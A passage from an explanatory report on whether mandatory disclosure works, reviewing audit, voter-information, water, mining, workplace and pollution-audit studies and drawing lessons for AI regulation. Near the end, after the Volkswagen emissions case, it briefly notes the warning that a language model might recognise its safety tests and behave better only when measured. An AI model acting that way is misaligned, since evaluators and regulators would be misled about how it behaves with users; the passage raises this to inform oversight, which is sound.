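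The audits also seem to have shifted some of the corruption into hiring. The auditors checked accounts and inspected roads, but did not check who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on it for pay, a large increase given that only 30% of households had a paid worker on the project. Olken thinks favouritism is the most likely explanation, though he doesn't regard the evidence as conclusive. Officials under scrutiny may instead have hired people they could rely on. If Olken is right, officials replaced one form of corruption with another, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts when monitors watch only one of several tasks.

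In a second part of the experiment, Olken's team tried to get villagers to do the monitoring. Project officials already had to explain their spending at public meetings, but few people outside the village elite attended. The team distributed hundreds of invitations in some villages, and in others also handed out anonymous comment forms, which were summarised at the meetings. Attendance rose by about 40% in the villages that received only invitations. Missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

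The invitations alone cut missing wages by between 14 and 22 percentage points but had no measurable effect on missing materials, which were a much larger part of the cost. A common fraud was to persuade people to work unpaid and then bill the project for their wages. A worker who found out could demand the money. Missing gravel only made the road slightly worse for everyone, so no one had much reason to start a fight over it. Ignorance is unlikely to explain why villagers didn't challenge the missing materials, since their suspicions tracked inflated prices for materials but not missing wages.

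Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the experiment in a paper also titled *Monitoring Corruption*. They found that the invitations and comment forms had a large effect where there was no guaranteed audit, and that the effect disappeared where there was one. They attribute this to people leaving the job to a credible official auditor. Olken assigned the two treatments randomly and independently, so this comparison is still randomised, though it relies on smaller groups. The original averages therefore don't show that public scrutiny is useless where no regulator is at work.

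The audits also don't show what a confidential inspection would achieve, because they combined an inspection with a public reading of the results. An AI regulator that examined a hospital's hiring records and kept its findings confidential would be repeating only the inspection.

### Brazilian mayors and local radio

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they spent federal money. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spent around 10 days in each place. The government sent the findings to prosecutors and the local legislature, put a summary online and gave it to the media.

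In São Francisco do Conde, auditors found that the municipality had paid 5 million reais for a nine-kilometre road that should have cost about 1 million. The contractor had no construction experience, had paid another firm 1.8 million to do the work, and had given the mayor's family an apartment.

Some of these reports came out before the municipal elections of October 2004 and some after. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan used the timing as an experiment. Among 373 municipalities whose mayors could stand again, they compared the 205 audited before the election with the 168 audited afterwards, matching mayors with the same number of corrupt violations. Only voters in the first group could have read about the violations before they voted.

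Mayors audited before the election were on average 3.6 percentage points less likely to win another term, a difference well within the margin of error. The effect of publication depended on how many violations were reported. With two violations, publication cut a mayor's chance of re-election by about seven points, from a base of around 40%. With three, the drop was almost fourteen points. In municipalities with a local radio station, publication lowered the chance by eleven points for mayors with two violations and raised it by seventeen points for mayors with none.

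Those figures are consistent with voters having already assumed some corruption and changing their minds only when a report differed from their expectations. A disclosure law may therefore seem to have no effect on average even while it helps good performers and hurts bad ones. The same could happen with AI incident reports if customers initially assume that all vendors have about the same failure rate.

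The lottery did not assign radio stations, so places that had one could differ from the rest in other ways that mattered. The result held when Ferraz and Finan controlled for education, urbanisation, political competition and other differences. It is also plausible, because few Brazilians read a newspaper and local stations ran phone-in programmes about bad public services. Rival candidates also publicised the audits. In the small city of Viçosa, the challenger showed the audit report on a large screen in the town centre, and the mayor lost by 200 votes.

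### Six trials of informing voters

Campaign groups often try to produce the same effect directly by giving voters facts about their representatives. Dunning, Grossman and colleagues tested this in a set of trials known as Metaketa I, reported in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (2019). Separate teams agreed on a common design and registered their joint analysis before they saw any data. They planned seven trials and completed six: two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. Within two months of an election, voters received a flyer, text message or video comparing their politician's record with others' on matters such as irregular spending, attendance in parliament and the quality of public services.

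The teams asked most voters beforehand what they thought of the politician, so they could tell whether the message would be good or bad news. Voters' opinions were almost unrelated to the measured performance (a correlation of 0.05), so the message could easily be either. Yet across some 24,000 observations, support for the incumbent rose by 0.6 points after good news and 0.4 points after bad news, and neither change is distinguishable from zero. The teams had a good chance of detecting an effect if the messages had changed about five votes in every hundred. They reran the analysis in nearly 19,000 ways, and the conclusion changed little.

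The most likely reason is that most voters did not change their opinions. On average, the messages had no detectable effect on what people thought of a politician's honesty or effort. Some recipients also had trouble understanding the messages.

These results may differ from those of the Brazilian audits partly because the researchers measured different things. Dunning and colleagues' Metaketa trials measured the share of voters who backed the incumbent, whereas Ferraz and Finan's main result is the mayor's chance of winning. A shift of two or three points in the vote can decide a close race. The trials' confidence interval for bad news extends to a loss of 2.8 points, so they don't rule out a modest effect of about that size.

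How people receive information probably matters too. Radio listeners know that others in their town can hear the same programme, while someone who gets a flyer doesn't know whether the neighbours got one. Three of the Metaketa teams also tried giving the information in public, and in their pooled results good news significantly raised support. Bad news still had no clear effect, and one of the three studies accounts for most of the increase. The results from the comment forms in Java also suggest that shared knowledge matters. Adding the forms to the invitations did not make villagers more likely to raise corruption at a meeting, but it did make them more likely to take serious action, such as replacing a supplier. Olken's explanation is that people dared to back a complaint once they knew that others shared it.

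### Legislators in Vietnam

In all these cases, the people who read the information could at least vote. In *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012) studied the National Assembly of Vietnam, a one-party state where voters have much less influence. They worked with VietnamNet, the country's best-known online newspaper, to build web pages for 144 randomly chosen delegates. The pages carried debates, a scorecard and transcripts of the sessions in which delegates question ministers. They then compared these delegates with colleagues who had no page.

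On average, the pages did not change how delegates behaved. But in provinces where more people had internet subscriptions, delegates with a page became more timid. Where about 8% of people had subscriptions, as in the two largest cities, these delegates asked significantly fewer questions and criticised ministers directly over 12% less than the comparison group did. Delegates with a page were also 10% less likely to return after the 2011 election. There was no sign that voters had turned against them. Party leaders had declined to nominate them again or had put them in districts that were harder to win.

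Prat's model predicts this conformity, though the delegates' motive was probably fear of embarrassing the leadership rather than a wish to look competent. Scorecards for members of parliament in Uganda, where elections are competitive, seem to have had the opposite effect. Malesky and colleagues cite a pilot analysis in which members with a scorecard became 50% more likely to take part in later sessions.

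The finding about timidity is less secure than the experiment's design might suggest, because the lottery decided who got a page but not which provinces had the internet. The researchers call these later results more speculative. *Sunshine works*, a comment by Anderson published by the World Bank, disputes their pessimism about transparency. The lower re-election rate doesn't depend on the comparison between provinces. It is also the more worrying result, because the page led to a sanction imposed by people other than those the transparency was supposed to serve.

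### Choosing among AI systems

Only one of these experiments is about AI. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, recruited 330 people online and gave each of them 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten US cents.

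Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score from testing. Every good system scored high, but so did a third of the bad ones, which had learned from poor data and failed outside the test. A last group, with nine bad systems and one good one, saw the quality of each system's data as well as its score, so they could pick out the good one every time.

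Suppose six of the ten systems are bad. Someone who picks one at random can expect a correct answer 45% of the time, less than the 55% that the researchers assumed people would manage unaided. Someone who picks only from the six systems with high scores, four good and two bad, can expect 65%. The incomplete score therefore makes delegating more accurate than answering unaided.

Participants who saw scores delegated about as often as those who didn't, but chose better systems. In each set of ten decisions, they made roughly one more correct decision when three or six systems were bad. When nine were bad, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero, because three of the four high-scoring systems were bad. Participants without scores found out after each decision whether it had been right, yet their estimates of how many systems were bad hardly improved.

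The fully informed group got about three more answers in ten right than people who saw only names. But they handed over only 58% of their decisions, although they could always find a system that was right 90% of the time. This cost them nearly a fifth of their potential earnings. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may overrate their own judgement, want to stay in control or distrust AI regardless of the label. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the group had only 30 members.

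The result gives more support to simple labels than to complete disclosure, since a rough score next to the button steered people away from most of the bad products. But the simulated sellers could not choose what to reveal, tune their systems to the test or leave the market. If a third of bad systems pass a test today, more may pass it once sales depend on the result. The gap between 90% and 15% is also far larger than a hospital would find between two commercial hiring tools. The study left out fairness and safety, which are harder to put on a label than accuracy.

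### Whether readers could act, and who imposed the sanction

People in all these experiments received largely accurate information, and many did nothing with it. Those who acted mostly had something definite to gain and a way to get it. The Javanese worker could claim his wages at the meeting, and the participant in the AI study could earn more coins by clicking on a different system. Having a formal power was not enough, since voters in the Metaketa trials could vote but the information did not change how they voted.

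The nurse in the hiring example has no such remedy. The hospital could switch vendors, but nothing in the AI study suggests that a buyer will do so to spare someone else harm. To protect her, a disclosure rule would need to inform someone who can act for her, such as a regulator, a tribunal or a newspaper the hospital fears.

Sanctions clearly affected people in office, but the conduct they punished depended on who controlled them. Brazilian voters used the audit reports against mayors who had more violations. Vietnamese leaders punished delegates whose questions had become more visible. Publishing an actor's conduct therefore strengthens whoever already has power over that actor. For an AI developer, this may well be an investor or a large customer rather than the public. If the customer wants fast releases, it could punish a developer that publishes its reasons for delaying a model.

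The Javanese audits come closest to something a regulator could copy, because the inspection was certain and officials knew about it before they spent the money. A regulator that inspected one hiring system in twenty-five would only match the baseline 4% chance of an audit in Olken's experiment.

### Why nobody can randomise the largest developers

Olken's experiment had 608 villages, but only a few companies build the most capable AI models. Random assignment needs many participants to even out differences between the groups, and these companies differ in size, products and owners. Suppose a government required disclosure from three of six developers, chosen by lot. Even the clearest result, with all three turning out safer than the other three, would happen by chance one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six. A weaker result would be too likely to occur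 by chance to show that disclosure worked.

A disclosure rule imposed on some companies would also affect companies in the comparison group. Olken worried that auditing one village would frighten officials in the next, so he assigned audits to whole subdistricts. Large developers sell to the same customers and read each other's reports. If one had to publish its incidents, the others might start recording theirs in case the rule was extended to them, and the comparison would then understate the rule's effect.

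Auditors, researchers or a newspaper wrote what people read in these experiments, but a large developer writes its own system card, with help from lawyers, and may have influenced what the rule requires. The experiments therefore provide evidence about how readers respond and how sanctions work once sound information exists, but hardly any about whether a company will produce it. Participants also had only one road, one election or half an hour of decisions in which to learn how to satisfy the letter of a rule, whereas a company has years.

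Governments could randomise the organisations that use AI, which are far more numerous. A city with 400 employers that screen applicants by software could draw lots to decide which 200 must publish their pass rates this year and which 200 next year, then compare how the two groups treat similar applicants. Brazil's lottery is evidence that a government can hold such a draw in public, with the press and political parties watching. The second group would know that they had to publish next year, and some of them would probably fix problems in their screening before then.

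## Natural experiments with laws that made firms publish results

Governments rarely choose at random who must publish, so researchers usually compare organisations that a disclosure law covers with similar ones that it doesn't. These natural experiments provide weaker evidence than randomised trials, because the two groups might have diverged even without the law. But unlike the trials in Java and Brazil, they cover organisations that had to publish bad news about themselves year after year and had plenty of time to adapt.

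### The action cycle

Fung, Graham and Weil compared eighteen disclosure policies, fifteen American and three international, in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They call such policies targeted transparency because each makes organisations publish specified facts to achieve a specified aim, such as fewer injuries. Freedom of information laws, by contrast, open up government records in general.

The policies are supposed to work through what Fung and colleagues call an action cycle:

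1. An organisation publishes the facts that the law requires.
2. Users notice the facts and understand them.
3. Users act differently, for example by eating somewhere else.
4. The organisation notices the change and works out the reason for it.
5. The organisation improves.

The cycle can break at any step, and even if every step works, the disclosure can fail to achieve its aim. For example, shoppers might read a nutrition label and switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, which would change what they buy without reducing heart disease.

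Fung and colleagues think a disclosure policy succeeds when the information fits the way people already make decisions. Users have to want the information, understand it, and receive it when and where they make their choice. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window meets all three conditions. The safety sheets that American employers must keep on hazardous chemicals do much worse. In one study, workers understood only about 60% of the information on the sheets, and even those who understood it might have had no other job to go to.

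The book rates eight of the eighteen policies, using other researchers' studies.

| Policy | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Company financial reports | Highly effective | Investors use them routinely, and managers watch how investors react |
| Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles | Highly effective | Diners see the grade at the door |
| Mortgage lending figures by race, sex and income | Highly effective | Campaign groups and bank regulators put pressure on lenders |
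| Nutrition labels | Moderately effective | Many shoppers choose by price and taste |
| Toxic pollution reports | Moderately effective | Regulators and some companies reacted, but most residents did not |
| Workplace chemical sheets | Moderately effective | Some employers switched to safer chemicals, but workers struggled with the sheets |
| Death rates in heart surgery | Ineffective | Few patients or referring doctors used them, though New York had better results than Pennsylvania |
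| Notice of factory closures and mass layoffs | Ineffective | The notice came too late to change the decision or help much with finding work |

Mortgage lending is the closest of these to the nurse's case, because it also concerned discrimination against applicants. Campaign groups used the published figures to build public cases against particular banks and then negotiated with those banks, so rejected borrowers did not have to read the figures themselves. The groups had leverage because a separate law required regulators to consider a bank's record of serving its community when the bank asked permission to merge, and banks tended to improve their lending before they applied. It is hard to say how much the figures would have achieved without that law.

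The ratings are informed judgements, not measurements. Fung and colleagues themselves scored both how well each policy fitted people's routines and how well it worked, so the close match between the two scores supports their theory less than it appears to.

### A disputed success in Los Angeles

Restaurant grades became the favourite example of disclosure that works. Los Angeles County adopted them in 1997. Inspectors scored each restaurant on a 100-point checklist that covered things like rodent droppings and handwashing. According to *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004), a 2003 study by the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that restaurants with high grades earned more and those with a C earned less, that hygiene improved, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses.

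The hospital finding has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined it with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They pointed out that a very large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before Los Angeles introduced grades, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. It fell in much the same way in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

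Their reply concerns illness, so diners may still have moved to restaurants with better grades, but the policy was meant to prevent illness. Higher hygiene scores are poor evidence of success by themselves, since an inspector who knows that a C will hurt the owner's business may hesitate to give one. In the terms of *Full Disclosure*, the grades probably had effects, but nobody has shown convincingly that they were effective.

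### Drinking water

Since 1999, American water suppliers have had to give their customers an annual report that lists any breach of a legal standard. In Massachusetts, suppliers serving 10,000 people or more had to mail the report to every household, while smaller ones only had to make it available (Bennear and Olmstead, *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*). Bennear and Olmstead's full study, *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008), covers 517 suppliers from 1990 to 2003. Before the rule, a large supplier broke a standard about once every two years. Having to mail the report cut large suppliers' violations by 30 to 44%, and their more serious health violations by 40 to 57%.

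Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, extended the research to 46,900 suppliers across the country, using a different dividing line of 500 customers. Suppliers with more than that had to publish the report, for instance in a local newspaper, while the rest could offer it on request. Baker and colleagues paired each larger supplier with a small one in the same region, with the same type of owner and water source and a similar record of violations.

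Publication reduced health violations by about a third, from an average of 0.12 per supplier per year to about 0.08. The improvement appeared in the first year and lasted through 2001, when the data end. Fung, Graham and Weil had expected it to fade, because suppliers gained little from disclosure and no citizens' groups were pressing them. Stricter forms of publication, such as mailing the report or posting it online, made no consistent difference.

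One reason for caution is that about two-fifths of the estimated effect comes from small suppliers getting worse. In the raw averages, violations fell by 0.023 among suppliers that had to publish and rose by about 0.016 among the small suppliers in the comparison group. Counting that rise as part of the effect is legitimate if the larger suppliers would also have got worse without the rule. Baker and colleagues have some support for this assumption, because they found no difference between the groups when they pretended that the rule had started in 1994, 1995, 1996 or 1997.

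The effect also depends on the biggest suppliers. When Baker and colleagues excluded suppliers serving more than 10,000 people and fully controlled for size, they could no longer detect it. Small-town suppliers may have barely responded.

The quality of the records is also a problem. Federal auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health violations to the national database. Suppliers that expect customers to read about violations have a new reason to avoid recording them, and earlier research in Massachusetts had found suppliers taking samples strategically. Random gaps would only make an effect harder to detect, but strategic ones could also bias the results. Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationally because the detailed records were on paper.

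They could check for one kind of displacement. Chlorine kills microbes but creates by-products that may cause cancer. People seem to worry more about germs than about a slightly higher risk of cancer decades later, so a supplier could have protected its reputation by adding more chlorine. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict something like this. Violations of the by-product standard did not rise, although they were so rare that a modest increase would have been hard to detect.

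It isn't clear why the suppliers improved, and neither study observed what managers did. Nearly every supplier is a local monopoly, so customers could not switch, and even a general move to bottled water would barely have reduced sales, because drinking accounts for perhaps 3% of household water use. Bennear and Olmstead thought political pressure was the most likely explanation. They doubted that suppliers had learned anything from compiling the reports, because suppliers already had to report the same violations to the state. But in the national study, the effect did not clearly vary with customers' income, race or politics, as it might have if angry residents had caused it, so Baker and colleagues lean towards the view that managers learned how to prevent violations.

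The middle of the action cycle is therefore missing, or at least invisible. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, accept that this can happen and describe water suppliers and chemical companies as responding before the public had reacted. This is fairly encouraging for AI, because a rule could work even if few people read the reports. But a developer may not know how to stop its model from occasionally giving dangerous medical advice, whereas a water supplier with too many bacteria knows broadly what to do about them.

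### Mine safety records

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine had received more than 600 citations for safety violations in the previous 18 months, according to Columbia University's State of the Planet. In response, Congress used the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks, to make publicly traded mining companies include their safety records in their financial reports.

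The Dodd-Frank Act made some mine owners include their safety records in their financial reports, where investors would see them. Anyone could already look up these records on the federal mine safety agency's website, so the law's effects can't be due to new information. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to report this way with mines whose owners did not. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that the mines covered by the law had about 11% fewer safety citations and 13% fewer injuries, and that their productivity fell by 0.9%. That small loss makes the safety improvement more believable, because a company that was only changing its paperwork would have had no reason to dig more slowly.

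Christensen and colleagues think investors were responsible. A company must also file an urgent notice when an inspector finds an imminent danger at one of its mines. When the news appeared in such a filing as well as on the agency's website, rather than on the website alone, the typical fall in share price was 1.4 percentage points larger, and mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much.

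Another study casts some doubt on that explanation. *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* (2020) found that share prices did not react to the safety incidents that coal companies listed in their regular reports, and found only mixed evidence of a reaction to fatal accidents. Both studies could be right, since an urgent notice of danger is more alarming than an incident listed in a quarterly report. If so, most of what the law made companies publish had no visible effect on investors.

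The bigger doubt is about timing, because Congress passed the law soon after a disaster. If the explosion itself frightened listed companies more than private ones, or led inspectors and journalists to watch them more closely, their mines would have become safer without any new disclosure.

Evidence from other countries is broadly consistent with the mining result. *The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure Around the World* (Krueger, Sautner and colleagues, 2021) found that harmful environmental and social incidents became less likely after countries made companies report on such matters. But governments that introduce reporting rules may well tighten other rules at the same time, so comparing countries is less convincing than comparing mines under the same safety laws.

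### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

A regulator can also publish results itself. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law in 29 American states, standardised its practice of issuing press releases about serious offenders. If an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions, the agency normally sent a press release to local newspapers and trade magazines.

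Johnson (2017), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff as a natural experiment. An employer fined $41,000 is probably no more dangerous than one fined $39,000, but crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by 25 to 30 percentage points. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, and Johnson found no sign that inspectors or employers were adjusting penalties to fall on one side of it. He then looked at the results of inspections at other workplaces in the same industry over the next three years. He used only inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, because a press release might prompt workers to complain and so change which workplaces got inspected.

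A press release about an offender led to 73% fewer violations at other workplaces within five kilometres, which also had fewer serious accidents. An ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28 to 48%, so employers seem to have improved more from reading about a neighbour than they would have from being inspected themselves. The effect was weaker over a wider area. Johnson estimated in a 2022 presentation of the research that employers within 50 kilometres improved about 75% as much as they would have if OSHA had inspected every one of them.

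Johnson concluded in a 2017 draft that one press release had as much effect as at least 40 inspections, and raised the figure to 210 in the published 2020 version. This estimate depends heavily on how many employers one assumes heard the news, so it is less reliable than the finding that violations fell.

The estimate also comes from unusual cases. Only about 1% of inspections led to penalties above the cutoff, so the results may not apply to publicity about ordinary offenders. Johnson left out two of OSHA's ten regions, including the one that covers New York, because they did not appear to follow the rule. Employers who saw a press release may also have been reminded of OSHA and worried more about an inspection than about their reputation.

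Johnson's results for trade unions count against the explanation that employers feared an inspector. Employers improved a lot after a press release about a neighbour where unions were strong, even if their own workers did not belong to one, but did not improve at all where unions were weak. Fear of an inspector should have affected employers in both kinds of place. This isn't proof, because places with strong unions tend to differ in other ways too, but it fits the results from the Javanese villages, where people acted on information when they had something to demand and a way to demand it. The press releases also had a larger effect in places with healthy local newspapers.

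The regulator writes the press release, so the offender can't soften it, but the regulator can stop issuing them. ENR's *OSHA's First Trump-Era Press Releases Omit Sting For Employers* reported that OSHA issued none between 19 January 2017, the day before a new president took office, and 23 February, when it publicised a safety partnership with a trade group in Ohio. Under a later administration OSHA was naming offenders again. In August 2026 it announced proposed fines of $496,000 for a brick manufacturer in Pennsylvania.

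### What AI outcome reporting has and lacks

In the water, mining and workplace studies, a government body was already collecting the facts and could punish offenders. Publication added to the pressure from inspection, so we can't learn from these studies what publication would achieve instead of inspection. Most organisations that use AI to screen job applicants have no inspector who regularly checks their results. If the nurse's hospital published its pass rates, there would often be no official record to compare them with.

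The studies also had a shared measure. A breach of the bacteria standard means much the same in Ohio as in Texas. Most harms from AI have no agreed unit, and Weil and colleagues advise governments to look for another tool when there is no accepted measure or when the responsible agency cannot oversee the disclosure system. They suggest banning harms that are unacceptable at any level, as with mercury in food. Hiring is one of the more promising areas for disclosure, because regulators can define pass rates by age, sex or race in the same way for every employer.

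Developers of general-purpose models are harder to compare than water suppliers, which all do the same job. People may use one developer's model mostly to write code and another's to answer medical questions. The developers also differ greatly in size. If one reports 2,000 harmful incidents in a billion conversations and a smaller one reports 500 in 50 million, the larger developer's total is four times as high, but its rate is two per million conversations, compared with ten for the smaller one. An AI incident report that omits the amount of use is likely to mislead people, as journalists did when they treated the pounds of chemicals that factories released as a ranking of danger.

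An AI disclosure law could direct information to customers and investors, as Dodd-Frank did with mine safety. They have leverage but little reason to use it for rejected applicants. A nurses' union might be able to force the hospital to change its screening, but its members already have jobs there. The mortgage example suggests a more dependable arrangement, in which a public body considers the hospital's hiring record before granting something the hospital wants, such as funding or permission to expand.

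AI also lacks earlier data for comparison. Baker and colleagues could measure the effect of the water reports because the government had been recording violations since long before 1998. If a law makes companies start counting and publishing AI incidents at the same time, nobody will know how many there were before. Reported incidents may even rise at first as companies get better at finding them, which would make a working rule look like a failure. A regulator could avoid this by collecting the figures confidentially for two years before publishing any.

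## Comparing published results with independent measurements

Baker and colleagues could not rule out that some water suppliers had reduced their reported violations by choosing when and where to take samples. To settle a question like that, researchers need a second measurement that the organisation doesn't control. With such measurements, they have found organisations gaming their figures in four ways: reporting false numbers, choosing easier cases, behaving well only while someone is measuring, and relabelling a bad result as something that doesn't count.

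### False figures

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. An auditing firm could work for the same factory for only three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost around 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably didn't take all the required samples.

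Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 factories, mostly textile plants, and randomly chose 233 of them for a system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever they found.
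3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust from the boilers), but the engineers found that 59% did.

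The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they would pass without looking suspiciously low. The table shows the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Old-system auditors also reported fewer very clean factories than the engineers found. Inventing a modest pass was presumably cheaper than measuring an excellent one.

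Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system reduced such false passes by about 80%, though some readings still clustered just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so better auditors don't explain the change.

Average pollution from the factories then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which Duflo and colleagues describe in a later summary as a 28% reduction. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's power in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 50% above the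 limit, it did so in under 10% of cases.

A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group also account for part of the estimate. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They also can't tell which of the four changes mattered most, since every factory in the new system got all four. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, so that change probably helped. Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

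City officials in China also had a reason to report good numbers, because their superiors judged them partly on air quality. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) studied the daily figures that Chinese cities reported between 2001 and 2010. In about half the cities, suspiciously many days just met the threshold for a "blue sky" day.

The central government later introduced automatic monitors. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) found that reported levels of airborne particles (PM10) rose by 35% as soon as a city's monitoring became automatic, and stayed higher. Cities made the switch on different dates, so the weather and the economy are unlikely to explain the rise. The new equipment may account for some of it. People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters after the switch, which suggests that many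 had believed the old figures.

In the United States, food companies write their own nutrition labels, and officials rarely check them. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994, 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Some of these errors may have been innocent, since vitamin content varies between batches and declines in storage. The agency and the Department of Agriculture later stopped random sampling, so they no longer have a reliable way to tell whether labels have improved.

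Enforcement was just as limited. Between 1998 and 2008 the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Federal law doesn't let consumers sue over a false label, but it does let competitors. The juice maker POM Wonderful, for example, sued Coca-Cola over its claims about pomegranate juice. Competitors sue when a false claim reduces their sales, and a wrong figure for vitamin A rarely does.

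### Choosing easier cases

A figure can be accurate and still mislead if the organisation chooses which cases go into it. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began to publish report cards with death rates for heart bypass surgery. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see risks that the formula leaves out. Suppose the formula puts a frail patient's risk of death at 10% and the surgeon can tell that it is really 20%. If she operates on ten such patients, two will die on average but the formula will predict only one death, so she can protect her published record by turning them away.

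Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for such selection by studying elderly people admitted to hospital with a heart attack, a group that surgeons had not selected. They measured illness by hospital spending on each patient in the previous year, which surgeons could not alter afterwards. Once the report cards began, bypass patients in the two states with report cards became healthier relative to those elsewhere, without a matching change among heart attack patients as a whole. Hospitals performed more operations, mainly on healthier people, while sicker patients did worse. The report cards also improved the match between patients and hospitals, but the researchers concluded that patients were worse off overall, at least in the short run.

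Other researchers have reached more favourable conclusions. Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) found that deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 33% among elderly New Yorkers between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. That doesn't refute Dranove and Kessler's result, because deaths after surgery would also fall if surgeons turned away the patients most likely to die.

*The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004) presents a harder challenge. It found that New York hospitals with poor results lost relatively healthy patients to competitors and later improved their adjusted death rates. A hospital that was succeeding only by picking healthy patients would not have lost them. The data end in 1999, so hospitals may have moved from selecting patients to improving care as the scheme matured. The evidence that surgeons selected patients early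 on is fairly strong, but whether the report cards harmed patients over the longer term is still open.

Organisations can also fail to report at all. Roughly 30% of the factories in the Gujarat experiment filed no audit report in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, the dirtiest factories were especially likely not to file. The average pollution level in the reports would therefore have been too low even if every auditor had been honest.

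If the hospital in the hiring example had to publish its pass rate for applicants over fifty, it could similarly raise that rate by inviting only the strongest older candidates to apply. The nurse would be no better off. To detect this, a regulator would need to know who saw the advertisement as well as who applied.

### Behaving well only when measured

Factories in Gujarat knew in advance when an auditor was coming, under both the old and new audit systems. They could run their filters or burn less fuel that day, then return to normal the next. The auditor's reading would be accurate, but the regulator would learn little from it about the rest of the year. Duflo and colleagues ran their final survey about six months after the last audit visit, so one-day clean-ups can't explain the fall in pollution they found.

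In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and fully activated the pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Nobody had falsified the laboratory readings, and repeating the test would have produced the same result. Researchers at West Virginia University had discovered the discrepancy by attaching portable instruments to the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

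Rost warns that a language model that recognises its safety tests could behave in the same way without anyone intending it to. An outside auditor who reran the developer's standard tests would then confirm the developer's figure without learning how the model behaves with its users.

### Relabelling and the Toxics Release Inventory

Relabelling is hard to detect because each number may be correct under the reporting rules. Some of the best evidence concerns the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of chemical releases. The US Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Manufacturers must report every year how many pounds of each listed chemical their plants release into the air, water or land, though most of these releases are legal.

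In 1985 the congressman Henry Waxman estimated that American industry put 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, which companies angrily denied. Their own first reports came as a shock because they added up to 2.7 billion pounds, as Graham and Miller (2001) recount in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*.

*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the register lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day the figures came out in June 1989. *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999, mostly in the first five years.

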